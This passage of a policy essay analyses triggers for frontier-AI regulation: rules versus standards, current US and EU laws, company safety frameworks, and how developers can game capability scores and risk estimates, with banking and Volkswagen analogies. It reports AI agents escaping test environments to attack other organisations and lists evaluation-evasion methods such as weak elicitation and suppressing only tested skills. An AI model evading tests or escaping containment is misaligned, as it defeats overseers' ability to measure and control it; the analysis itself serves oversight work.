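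The standard needs writing only once, so each new version of the rule has to cover more than five decisions to be cheaper (10 + *n* < 3*n*), which takes seven and a half months at eight decisions a year. If the regulator could revise the rule for 4 units instead of writing a new one for 10, each version would need to cover more than two decisions, which takes about three months. The argument for standards is therefore weaker if a technical body can replace the tests without going back to the legislature.

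These sums count only the cost of writing and applying the law. With so much at stake in each decision, mistakes probably matter more. Let *e* be the amount by which the rule's mistakes cost more, per case, than the standard's. The rule is then cheaper overall when

*n*(2 − *e*) > 8

If *e* is 1, the rule is better than the standard only when there are more than eight cases, and if *e* is 2 or more, it is never better. But *e* could also be negative, because people can misinterpret a vague standard that seems to match the regulator's aim perfectly. Diver therefore describes a move towards precision as swapping errors of misapplication for errors of misspecification. Nobody has measured which kind would do more harm in AI regulation, so Kaplow's argument alone can't settle the question.

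Standards can also become more like rules as precedents accumulate, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) includes precedent when comparing rules and standards. Once a court has ruled that driving 75 on an empty road is reasonable, the next driver can rely on that ruling. With eight AI decisions a year, precedents would accumulate slowly, especially if each new model differs in important ways from the last.

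Diver's account of licensing also supports using standards. He noticed that regulators write vaguer conditions for granting licences than for prohibiting conduct. Licensing decisions are relatively rare, and each is a prediction about something large and complicated, which a simple rule is likely to get wrong. Approving the release of a frontier model fits this description well.

On the other hand, he expected precise rules for harmful conduct that is easy to conceal, such as unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. Developers can also easily conceal internal use of a dangerous model, so a regulator might want a precise trigger for such use even if it applied a general standard to releases.

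He also expected groups to prefer vague wording because more people can agree to it. The companies that accepted the Seoul commitments agreed that thresholds should exist but left each company to choose its own.

### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) applies this debate to frontier AI. It calls general standards "principles" and places every requirement on a spectrum from principles to specific rules. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" would be at the principles end. The paper's example of a possible rule is that a developer must evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. An outsider could easily confirm that the evaluation took place, but the rule wouldn't specify what result should trigger further safeguards.

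"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends that policymakers initially require developers to follow high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers follow them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. Some requirements could be rules from the start, and the system would probably become more rule-based over time.

To decide how specific a requirement should be, Schuett and his co-authors ask how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what behavior would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether companies' interests match the public's. For a catastrophe trigger, the first two questions favor a principle, since experts disagree widely about the risk. The last favors a specific rule, since they assume that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest. In that case, their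 framework calls for either more specific rules or considerable oversight. Because they choose principles, much depends on the quality of the oversight.

They also assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That is plausible for some work. For example, a reader who couldn't build an epidemic model like Righetti's can still spot its mislabelled row by multiplying his published figures. But the Halden simulator study shows that sound written reasoning can accompany a poor estimate.

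Schuett and colleagues list five other assumptions, including that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. They accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if people contest these assumptions.

Regulation doesn't always become more specific with experience. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome without preventing the accident at Three Mile Island. Schuett and his co-authors acknowledge that the comparison with AI is imperfect. The US military developed nuclear technology first, so nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the industry, whereas AI regulators are starting with less.

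### Hindsight, expertise and notice

Hindsight bias tends to make people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. Suppose the invented developer estimates a 0.01% yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack and releases its model, and an attack follows within months. A court applying a standard would have to decide whether the release was reasonable given what the developer knew beforehand. The attack is good evidence that the estimate was too low, but it doesn't show that the developer should have known that. Ten years without an attack could mislead a court the other way by making a careless estimate look sound.

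A fixed score avoids this problem because an attack doesn't change whether the model solved 54% or 60% of the tasks. A regulator that prefers a standard can reduce the bias by deciding before release, based on a written file that nobody can change later. Schuett and colleagues say regulators could require measures in advance such as licences and safety cases, which are structured written arguments that a system is safe enough.

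A regulator that knows less than the company may write a bad rule, but it may also lose disputes over what a general standard requires. The company knows what a safeguard would cost and how its model behaves, so it can claim that no reasonable developer would do more, and the regulator may be unable to show otherwise.

The problem is worse if the company applies the standard to itself and nobody can overrule its reading, because the company then decides how much the standard limits it. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview as an example. Google reported that the model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, and that revisions in the next few months might reach the critical level. Newman and her colleagues welcomed the disclosure but called it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold,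 whether the model had crossed it and what to do about it. They want governments, academics and civil society groups to help set thresholds, with margins of safety, and they doubt that industry-funded bodies can count as independent.

Companies also need notice, meaning a fair chance to know in advance what the law requires. ACUS, the body that advises US federal agencies on procedure, has generally favored precise rules. Between 1970 and 1975 it urged securities, immigration, parole, labor and banking officials to set out their policies more precisely. AI developers need notice early because they can't build strong security around a model's weights in the week after training ends. Outsiders need it too, because a rival or a journalist can't report a breach without knowing what counts as one. However, Diver points out that a complicated rule may give as little warning as a vague standard.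 A precise trigger also shows companies how to stay just below it.

A regulator applying a standard can give companies some notice by publishing worked examples or by telling a company early in training how it would treat the planned model. The company would still have less certainty than under a rule, but the regulator could change an example faster than a law.

### Facts that only the developer knows

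Judges can apply either kind of trigger only if someone can prove the relevant facts. Contract theorists distinguish between observable facts, which both parties can see, and verifiable facts, which a party can prove to a court. A restaurant owner and her chef may both know that the cooking has got worse, but if the owner can't prove it in court, she would find it hard to enforce a contract that cuts the chef's pay for bad cooking.

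Starting in the 1980s, Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of ownership on such gaps in contracts. People can't write enforceable terms for everything that matters, so somebody must have the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, and in their theory that is the owner of the assets involved. The same reasoning suggests that whenever nobody can prove a trigger has been met, the developer will in practice decide for itself, because it owns the model.

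A trigger that only the developer can assess is harder to enforce than a clause about the chef's cooking, because the other side doesn't know whether a breach has occurred. Placing evaluators inside the company helps by letting a second party see the facts. But that party may still be unable to prove what it saw to outsiders, a problem reflected in the limits on what Apollo can publish from its pilot at OpenAI.

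Economists have designed procedures that encourage two parties who both know the truth to reveal it, for example by letting one make a claim and the other pay to challenge it. These procedures might work between a developer and an embedded evaluator, but they can't work if only the developer knows the truth.

Lawmakers could make the facts easier to prove by requiring developers to keep test records and giving the regulator power to demand them, with penalties for false statements. Or they could make the obligation apply unless the developer shows that its model lacks the dangerous capability. The regulator would then not have to prove anything about a model it barely knows, and a developer with good evidence would have a reason to disclose it. Such a law would be deliberately over-inclusive, covering some harmless models. A developer might also find it very hard to satisfy, because a model's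 failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a capability.

### When a number is really a standard

A trigger can be a rule and still be impossible to verify, or a standard whose facts are easy to prove. These examples are invented:

| | An outsider can establish the facts | Only the developer can establish the facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | The released model solves 60% of these 50 published tasks, in this harness, averaged over ten attempts | An unreleased model solves 60% of the developer's private tasks, under settings fixed in advance |
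| **Standard** | The model caused "serious harm" in an incident that investigators have documented | The estimated yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 or more, by a method the developer chooses, using its private records |

A limit such as "estimated risk of 1 in 10,000" is a standard, not a rule, if the law leaves the method of estimating the risk open, even though it contains a number just as "solves 60% of these tasks" does. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is settled, and here nobody knows what the limit requires until an analyst has chosen a method.

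The hypothetical developer's damage estimate shows how much the choice can matter. The estimate is $300 million if 30% of hostile groups use the model and $1 billion if all of them do. Both assumptions are defensible, so the developer can come out under or over the $600 million limit depending on which one it uses. In this case, the limit constrains the developer no more than the phrase "an acceptable amount of damage" would, but the number makes it look as if somebody has already decided what is acceptable.

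A trigger based on a score can also become a standard, for instance if it doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets. But a regulator could settle the main choices behind a score, such as the model version, tasks, harness, number of attempts and grading, in a fairly short document. To do the same for a risk estimate, the regulator would have to define the harmful event, choose the data for every link in the chain and decide how the errors in different links are related.

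Doing all that would turn the risk limit into a rule, though a complicated one. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when someone decides its content, so a risk model with hundreds of fixed inputs can be a rule, while "unreasonable risk" is a very simple standard. If fixing the risk model raised the cost of writing the rule from 10 units to 50, with the other invented costs unchanged, the rule would need to cover more than 24 decisions to beat the standard. At eight decisions a year, the regulator's risk model would have to remain usable for more than three years.

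## What laws and company policies use as triggers today

None of the main laws and policies on frontier AI fixes a risk model in that way. Lawmakers use the size of a model or company to decide who has duties, and mostly leave developers to decide which capabilities are dangerous. The table shows what triggers the duty under each law or policy, who decides whether the trigger has been met, who may check that decision, and what can happen if it is wrong.

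| Instrument | What starts the duty | Who decides | Who may check | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | The developer, which must notify the Commission | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; limits on sales |
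| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | Risk tiers based mainly on capabilities | The developer | Outside evaluators; the AI Office | No separate penalty, but the Act's fines still apply |
| California SB 53 | Compute and revenue, then the developer's own capability thresholds | The developer | State officials; no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing; hiring an auditor is optional | The developer chooses whether to hire one | Auditors that the state designates or registers | A designated auditor can lose its status |
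| Illinois SB 315 | Compute and revenue, then the developer's own capability thresholds | The developer | A yearly independent auditor from 2028; state officials | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (in force January 2027) | Much the same as California SB 53 | The developer | State officials; no compulsory audit | Civil penalties |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Signing | The company | Outside auditors or evaluators working with the company | No legal penalty |
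| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Capability thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2, within an overall assessment of risk | Anthropic | Evaluators that Anthropic admits | State fines for breaking a published framework |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High and Critical capability thresholds | OpenAI's leadership, on its Safety Advisory Group's advice | Evaluators that OpenAI admits | As for Anthropic |
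| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Critical capability levels, with earlier warning levels | Google | Evaluators that Google admits | As for Anthropic |

### How far size triggers go

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on frontier developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's compute threshold is one-tenth as high and has no revenue condition.

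Revenue is easy to check against a company's accounts. An outsider can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Suppose the invented developer trained its model for 100 days on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the run used about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the Illinois line. At 60%, it used about 1.04 × 10²⁶, which is above it. An outsider would need the developer's logs to know the actual utilisation. The same run would cross the EU's line at only 6% utilisation, so an outsider wouldn't need the logs to check that.

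Size triggers determine whether a law applies, which is hardly in dispute for the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code, so they accept that they have duties under the Act for their models on the market. Outsiders want to know whether a particular model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, which can't be determined from compute or revenue.

### What the Illinois audit covers

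From January 2028, SB 315 requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The Act doesn't set those thresholds, but it defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

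The definition gives numbers for severity but not for probability. A developer could argue that a 0.01% yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack isn't "material", while a regulator could argue that the number of possible deaths makes it material.

The definition is stricter about comparisons with other AI models. Developers may disregard risks from information already available from public sources, but other AI models don't count as public sources. So a developer can't excuse its model's dangerous answers by showing that a competitor's model gives the same ones, which limits the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described.

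Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits of AI models (DLA Piper, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The verification covers the company's procedures, but the Act does not require auditors to rerun capability evaluations. In the invented case, an auditor would probably confirm that the developer ran its hacking test, compared the 54% with its 60% trigger and followed its own policy. The auditor could approve all of this without considering whether 50 tasks were enough.

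The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to read the material on site and can restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report. State officials can request the report, but the Act lets the developer redact that copy too, so the officials who decide whether to sue may know less than the auditor.

The developer pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the audit's result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Officials may have to decide whether a joint business group, like the one Accenture has with Anthropic, counts as a financial interest.

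Only the state's Attorney General can seek a fine against a developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The ban on false statements doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the invented developer got its 54% honestly but with a poor harness, it would probably avoid a fine even if a better team later got 70%. The Attorney General would have to show that the testing was unreasonable or broke the developer's own policy, which is much harder than showing that the score was too low.

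Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a full catastrophe. Nobody is reported to have been hurt in the July break-in at Hugging Face, so it would probably qualify only under the last item. That item covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI and the state could easily disagree about whether the break-in qualified.

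### Optional auditors in California

California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

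SB 813 doesn't specify a quantity to measure. Auditors propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods when they apply for designation, so two designated auditors could test the same model differently unless the agency's criteria prevent it. The working groups that advise on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies. Rival developers will therefore help decide how auditors check models, but SB 813 doesn't give them access to each other's models.

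In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. That gives developers some reason to pay for one.

### When company policies become enforceable

The state laws let developers set capability thresholds, so much depends on the companies' policies. Embedded evaluators can now see more of how Anthropic and OpenAI apply their policies, but the companies still make the decisions.

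Until recently, a company that misapplied its policy risked only its reputation. SB 53 now allows California to fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine per violation is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's 3% maximum would be $600 million.

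Companies can also change their policies. SB 315 will require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold, such a rule would have let outsiders compare the company's reasons with the change. However, the Act does not let the state reject a justification it finds weak.

### How outside raters score the policies

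The same assessment, which SaferAI published in December 2025, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
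|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

Copying would bring the least improvement in the last row, which covers risk tolerances and thresholds. SaferAI suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing frontier AI risk may still need developing. A lack of methods would not explain why companies hadn't adopted the governance practices already available. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

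Outsiders can check these marks fairly easily, because SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 of them, with quotations from the frameworks. The marks cover companies' written commitments, not their conduct, and depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. SaferAI based its criteria on an earlier risk-management framework by some of its own staff, so a low score partly reflects how far a company is from SaferAI's preferred approach. The scores predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy. They aren't comparable with the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators covering many safety practices besides the frameworks.

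### Why companies word thresholds broadly

Developers such as Microsoft defend broad wording mainly by arguing that the science is unsettled, and SaferAI accepts that the discretion this wording gives them may be pragmatic. A company writing a threshold for a capability that no model yet has can't be sure which test will detect it, and a named benchmark may prove faulty within months, as SWE-bench Pro did.

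That argument justifies broad descriptions of capabilities better than broad promises about what the company will do. SaferAI found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who can veto a decision. A company can name the person who decides even if it is uncertain about its tests. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the level of risk they accept rise over time.

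Fines for breaking a published framework may give companies another reason to be vague, though developers don't cite this reason themselves. If the invented developer promises stronger security at 60% and does nothing when its model scores 62%, the state can prove a violation from two documents. If it promises stronger security once a model gives criminals "significant" help, it has much more room to argue. A law that enforces companies' own promises without setting a minimum puts the most precise company at the greatest legal risk.

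### Risk tiers in the EU's code

The EU's Code of Practice goes further than the state laws in specifying what a threshold should look like. Independent experts drafted it to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act, and its final version came out in July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*. It is voluntary, but the European Commission reports that most developers of the most advanced models have signed it.

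For each major risk, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, signatories to the safety chapter normally define risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and they may also include risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Signatories also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but can use words instead of numbers. The invented developer could therefore use a 60% hacking score as a tier and describe the risk of a mass-casualty attack as "very low".

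The code also requires independent outside evaluators as well as internal tests. A signatory can skip them if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. Outsiders may still be unable to check a measurable tier, because the developer can base it on private tasks.

The AI Office has the powers to close that gap. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to the market and impose fines (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days earlier, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually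 Have?*.

### The AI Office's first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some of the requests concerned security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The Office can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so it can punish a false statement without first proving that a model is dangerous.

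In October the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations. Some lawyers argued that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the escape is a trigger. An escape is easier to verify than a capability because the victim can help to prove it, but the duty begins only after safeguards have failed.

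On November 6, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI incidents. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters that it wanted to know how many there had been and which had happened in Europe (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Both companies had filed incident reports, but she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, even a strict reporting duty will miss some incidents.

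*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from that month in which Pour Demain and other groups made a broader complaint. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute as well as evaluation results. Compute may be the easiest quantity to check, but developers' figures for it still need to be verified.

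In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The sources said that the Act has exemptions for research, but that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Such a case would depend on what the companies knew about their test environments before the attacks, and most of the evidence would be in their own records.

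## How firms can game scores and risk estimates

Under nearly all of these laws and policies, the developer produces the numbers that would trigger its own duties. Suppose that reaching the 60% trigger would oblige the invented developer to spend $40 million on security and delay its release by two months. Lowering a model's first-trial score from 62% to 59% would avoid both, while lowering another model's score from 90% to 87% would avoid neither, so the temptation is strongest near the trigger. It can affect honest people too, because a team will look harder for mistakes in a test when it dislikes the result.

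### What happens to a measure that counts

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tended to break down once the authorities used them to steer monetary policy. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that thresholds for AI are subject to it (1.20 on the scale from -2 to 2). They agreed more strongly that companies may downplay risks to stay below a risk threshold (1.44) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54).

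Measures can also fail without any deception. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) discusses paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Suppose a teacher divides her time between test practice and teaching pupils to think for themselves, and cares only about her pay and her total hours. Only test practice raises her pay, so she spends all her time on it. On a fixed wage, she has no reason to neglect either task. The paper shows that a fixed wage can therefore be the best contract, even though it rewards nothing the school can measure.

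An AI developer's safety staff can either work on the skill that the trigger measures or look for dangers that no test covers. If only the score has consequences, the company will probably have them spend most of their time on the score. A duty that applied regardless of the score would remove that incentive, but it would also burden developers of harmless models.

### Lowering a score

Weak elicitation is the easiest way to get a lower score, and often the hardest to distinguish from a limited testing budget. The hypothetical model that averages 55% on single attempts solves about 80% of the tasks when it gets ten attempts at each, so a developer can stay under the trigger by reporting the single-attempt score.

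The choice of tasks matters as much. If a model solves 31 of 50 tasks, replacing four of the solved tasks with ones it can't solve lowers its score from 62% to 54%. The firm may have a good reason for each replacement, such as a fault in the old task.

Developers can also influence scores by choosing when to test, since an early version may score lower than the released model would. The surveyed experts favored testing before deployment (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a new version comes out (1.30). Doing all three would leave developers little room to pick a favorable time.

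Finally, a developer can train the model to do badly on the tested skill alone. This is harder to judge, because removing a dangerous skill is a real safeguard. If the skill is gone, the model will also fail new tasks of the same kind, and a little more training won't bring it back. If the training only suppressed the answers to familiar tasks, the model may still help an attacker whose problem differs slightly from them.

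Cohere warned that training compute thresholds could also encourage developers to game them instead of reducing risk, though Cohere is a developer that such thresholds might cover.

### Lowering a risk estimate

A developer can lower a risk estimate by choosing which scenarios to include. Suppose a developer's limit is $600 million and its estimate is $300 million, which covers only attacks on companies. If attacks on hospitals would add $400 million, the total is $700 million, which exceeds the limit. The developer could leave hospitals out, or compare each scenario with the limit separately and report that both pass.

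Developers can also lower a risk estimate by overstating how well their safeguards work. Suppose the $300 million estimate assumes that account checks keep out 70% of the hostile groups. If the checks really keep out only 35%, the estimate should be $650 million. Developers can also overstate the combined effect of several safeguards by treating them as independent. Two filters that each stop 90% of misuse would together let through 1% if they were independent, but 10% if the same trick defeats both.

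The choice of experts can matter even more. On the hardest task in SaferAI's malware pilot, one group's answers averaged about 72% and the other's 38%, compared with 25% without AI. The estimated uplift is therefore 47 points using the first group's answers and 13 using the second's. A company that knew the experts' views beforehand could cut its risk estimate by more than two-thirds by choosing which experts to invite.

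| What the developer does | Trace it leaves | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with poor tools or few attempts | The same model does better in product demonstrations or in other harnesses | A rival using the released model; an auditor who reads the settings and transcripts |
| Picks tasks the model fails | The task list changed after trial runs; the score is out of line with public tests of the same skill | An auditor who sees earlier drafts; a rival, for the public tests |
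| Tests an early version | Dates or file fingerprints don't match the released model | An auditor with both versions; a regulator with the training logs |
| Suppresses only the tested skill | Fresh tasks give much higher scores; related skills remain strong | An auditor who can write new tasks and retrain the model |
| Omits or splits scenarios | Known incidents fit none of the scenarios | Police, insurers, a regulator |
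| Takes too much credit for safeguards | Testers get through more often than the estimate assumes | An auditor; a rival or any other customer who tries the product |
| Picks reassuring experts | The list of people invited differs from the list of answers; a second panel disagrees | The experts themselves; a regulator that convenes another panel |

Most of the evidence of a manipulated risk estimate is in paperwork, where every choice may look defensible. Banking has the best-documented example.

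### How banks came to measure their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for how much capital they need. Its first agreement, in 1988, sorted loans into a few categories, each with a risk weight between 0% and 100%. Banks needed capital equal to at least 8% of a loan's value multiplied by its weight, so a €100 loan to a company, weighted at 100%, needed €8, and a €100 loan weighted at 50% needed €4.

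All company loans had the same risk weight, however safe the company, so a bank could lend to a riskier one and charge more interest without holding more capital. To remove that incentive, the Basel II agreement, introduced in 2007, let large banks calculate risk weights from their own estimates, including the probability that each borrower would default within a year.

The Committee had already let banks use their own models for trading risks, and Danielsson (2000) had warned about the results in *The Emperor has no Clothes*. He argued that market data depend on how traders behave, so analysis of calm periods gives little guidance in a crisis. He also thought the standard measure, value-at-risk (a loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed), misled regulators and could increase risk.

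Under Basel II, a bank in Germany had to show that it had used a risk model internally for at least three years, and supervisors examined each model before approving it. The bank then had to validate the model every year and adjust it if defaults didn't match the estimates.

### Two estimates for the same borrower

Supervisors approved the models portfolio by portfolio, so for several years the capital a bank needed depended on its own estimates for some loans but not others. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this to test whether the estimates changed when they affected capital. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 chose to use their own models.

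Often two of these banks had lent to the same company and both had to estimate its probability of default, but only one bank's estimate determined that bank's capital requirement. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that determined capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't, which reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Yet the loans whose capital requirements depended on the banks' estimates had similar or higher losses than the other loans. The banks also charged at least as much interest on them, which suggests that they knew these loans were no safer.

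Behn and colleagues also compared reported default probabilities with actual default rates. They calculated that using the actual rates would have raised the capital required for the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The calculation is rough, but the underestimates appeared in every year up to 2012, through both a downturn and a recovery.

The gap was widest for safe-looking borrowers, because the formula makes capital requirements fall fastest for them and banks therefore had the most to gain. Banks that were short of capital reported lower probabilities of default than other banks did for the same company. The gap was also wider under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs. The effect was smaller for the few companies with an outside credit rating, perhaps because a supervisor could compare the bank's figure with the rating.

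Estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans moved to the new system, so an inspector looking for altered numbers would have found little. But the underestimation was worse for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. Behn and colleagues describe this as "akin to Goodhart's law" and stress that their paper is not about outright fraud. They accept that other interpretations are possible, but think the most natural one is that banks used their discretion.

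Detecting this kind of gaming takes plenty of data. The study used the German central bank's records of loans of €1.5 million or more, and companies default often enough to count. An AI regulator may see eight releases a year and no catastrophes. But comparing two banks' estimates for the same company doesn't require any defaults. AI developers also estimate some of the same quantities as each other, such as the number of hostile groups, so a regulator could collect those figures and check whether developers close to their limits give lower ones.

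### When banks assessed the same portfolios

In 2013, the Basel Committee published the results of three comparisons it had run. In the first, 15 banks calculated the capital needed for identical hypothetical trading positions. The results differed substantially, but about a quarter of the variation came from multipliers that supervisors had applied to particular banks, usually without disclosing them (Basel Committee, *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk*, 2013). An outsider comparing the banks' published ratios would have wrongly attributed that part of the variation to the banks.

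In the second, published in July as *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), the Basel Committee asked 32 banks to rate the same governments, banks and large companies. It then calculated how much a benchmark capital ratio of 10% would change if each bank used the median bank's risk weights. The change was less than one percentage point for 22 of the banks, but as much as two for the outliers. The banks ranked borrowers in much the same order but disagreed about how risky they were, especially for governments, which rarely default and so provide little data.

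In December, a second *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* report on trading risks covered 17 banks and more complex positions. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirements was 24% to 30% of the average. When the Committee imposed common settings, such as the length of the data period, the variation in value-at-risk fell by only about a third. The remaining variation came from differences in the profit and loss histories that the banks had calculated for the same portfolios.

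### The floor and the banks' defence

Banks argue that their models pick up real differences in risk, and the Committee's evidence partly supports them. Across more than 100 banks, the Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in credit risk weights to differences in the banks' assets. It also said that internal models should measure risk more accurately than simple rules, and that some diversity among models is desirable because identical ones could make the financial system less stable.

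This defence is compatible with what happened in Germany. If one bank's loans are twice as risky as another's and both banks understate their risk by 25%, the first bank's reported risk is still twice the second's. The comparison with the median has the same weakness, because it reveals a bank that differs from the rest but not an error that all the banks share.

The Committee responded in 2017 by limiting how much a bank can gain from using its own models. It explained in *Finalising Basel III* (2017) that banks have an incentive to minimise risk weights. Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of the total under the Committee's standardised method. The Committee also stopped banks from using the most flexible kind of model for large companies and financial institutions. Banks must publish the standardised figures too (Basel Committee, 2017),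 so outsiders can see how much each bank's models lower its total. The floor was to rise in steps to 72.5% in 2027, but the Committee later postponed the schedule by a year.

The floor can penalise the wrong bank. Suppose the standardised method gives two banks €100 billion each. One has very safe loans and honestly estimates €60 billion. The other should report €90 billion but has shaded its estimate to €75 billion. The floor raises the safe bank to €72.5 billion but does not affect the other, whose estimate is already above that level. The European Banking Federation made a similar complaint in its 2016 letter *Finalisation of Basel III without output floors*, saying that the floor would affect the best-quality assets and that European supervisors were already reviewing and benchmarking the models. The complaint is fair, but the reviews that came before the German loans did not prevent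 the underestimates.

A floor also has to be based on figures that the firm doesn't control. In the December comparison, one floor on the results of trading models varied more between banks than the results themselves, because the banks calculated it with other internal models. A floor under an AI developer's risk estimate would have the same flaw if it relied on the developer's own private test scores.

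### A repeatable test that Volkswagen beat

American regulators tested cars' exhaust in a laboratory by running the cars on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Any competent laboratory could repeat the test and get nearly the same result. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and switched the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software was in about half a million cars there and 11 million worldwide.

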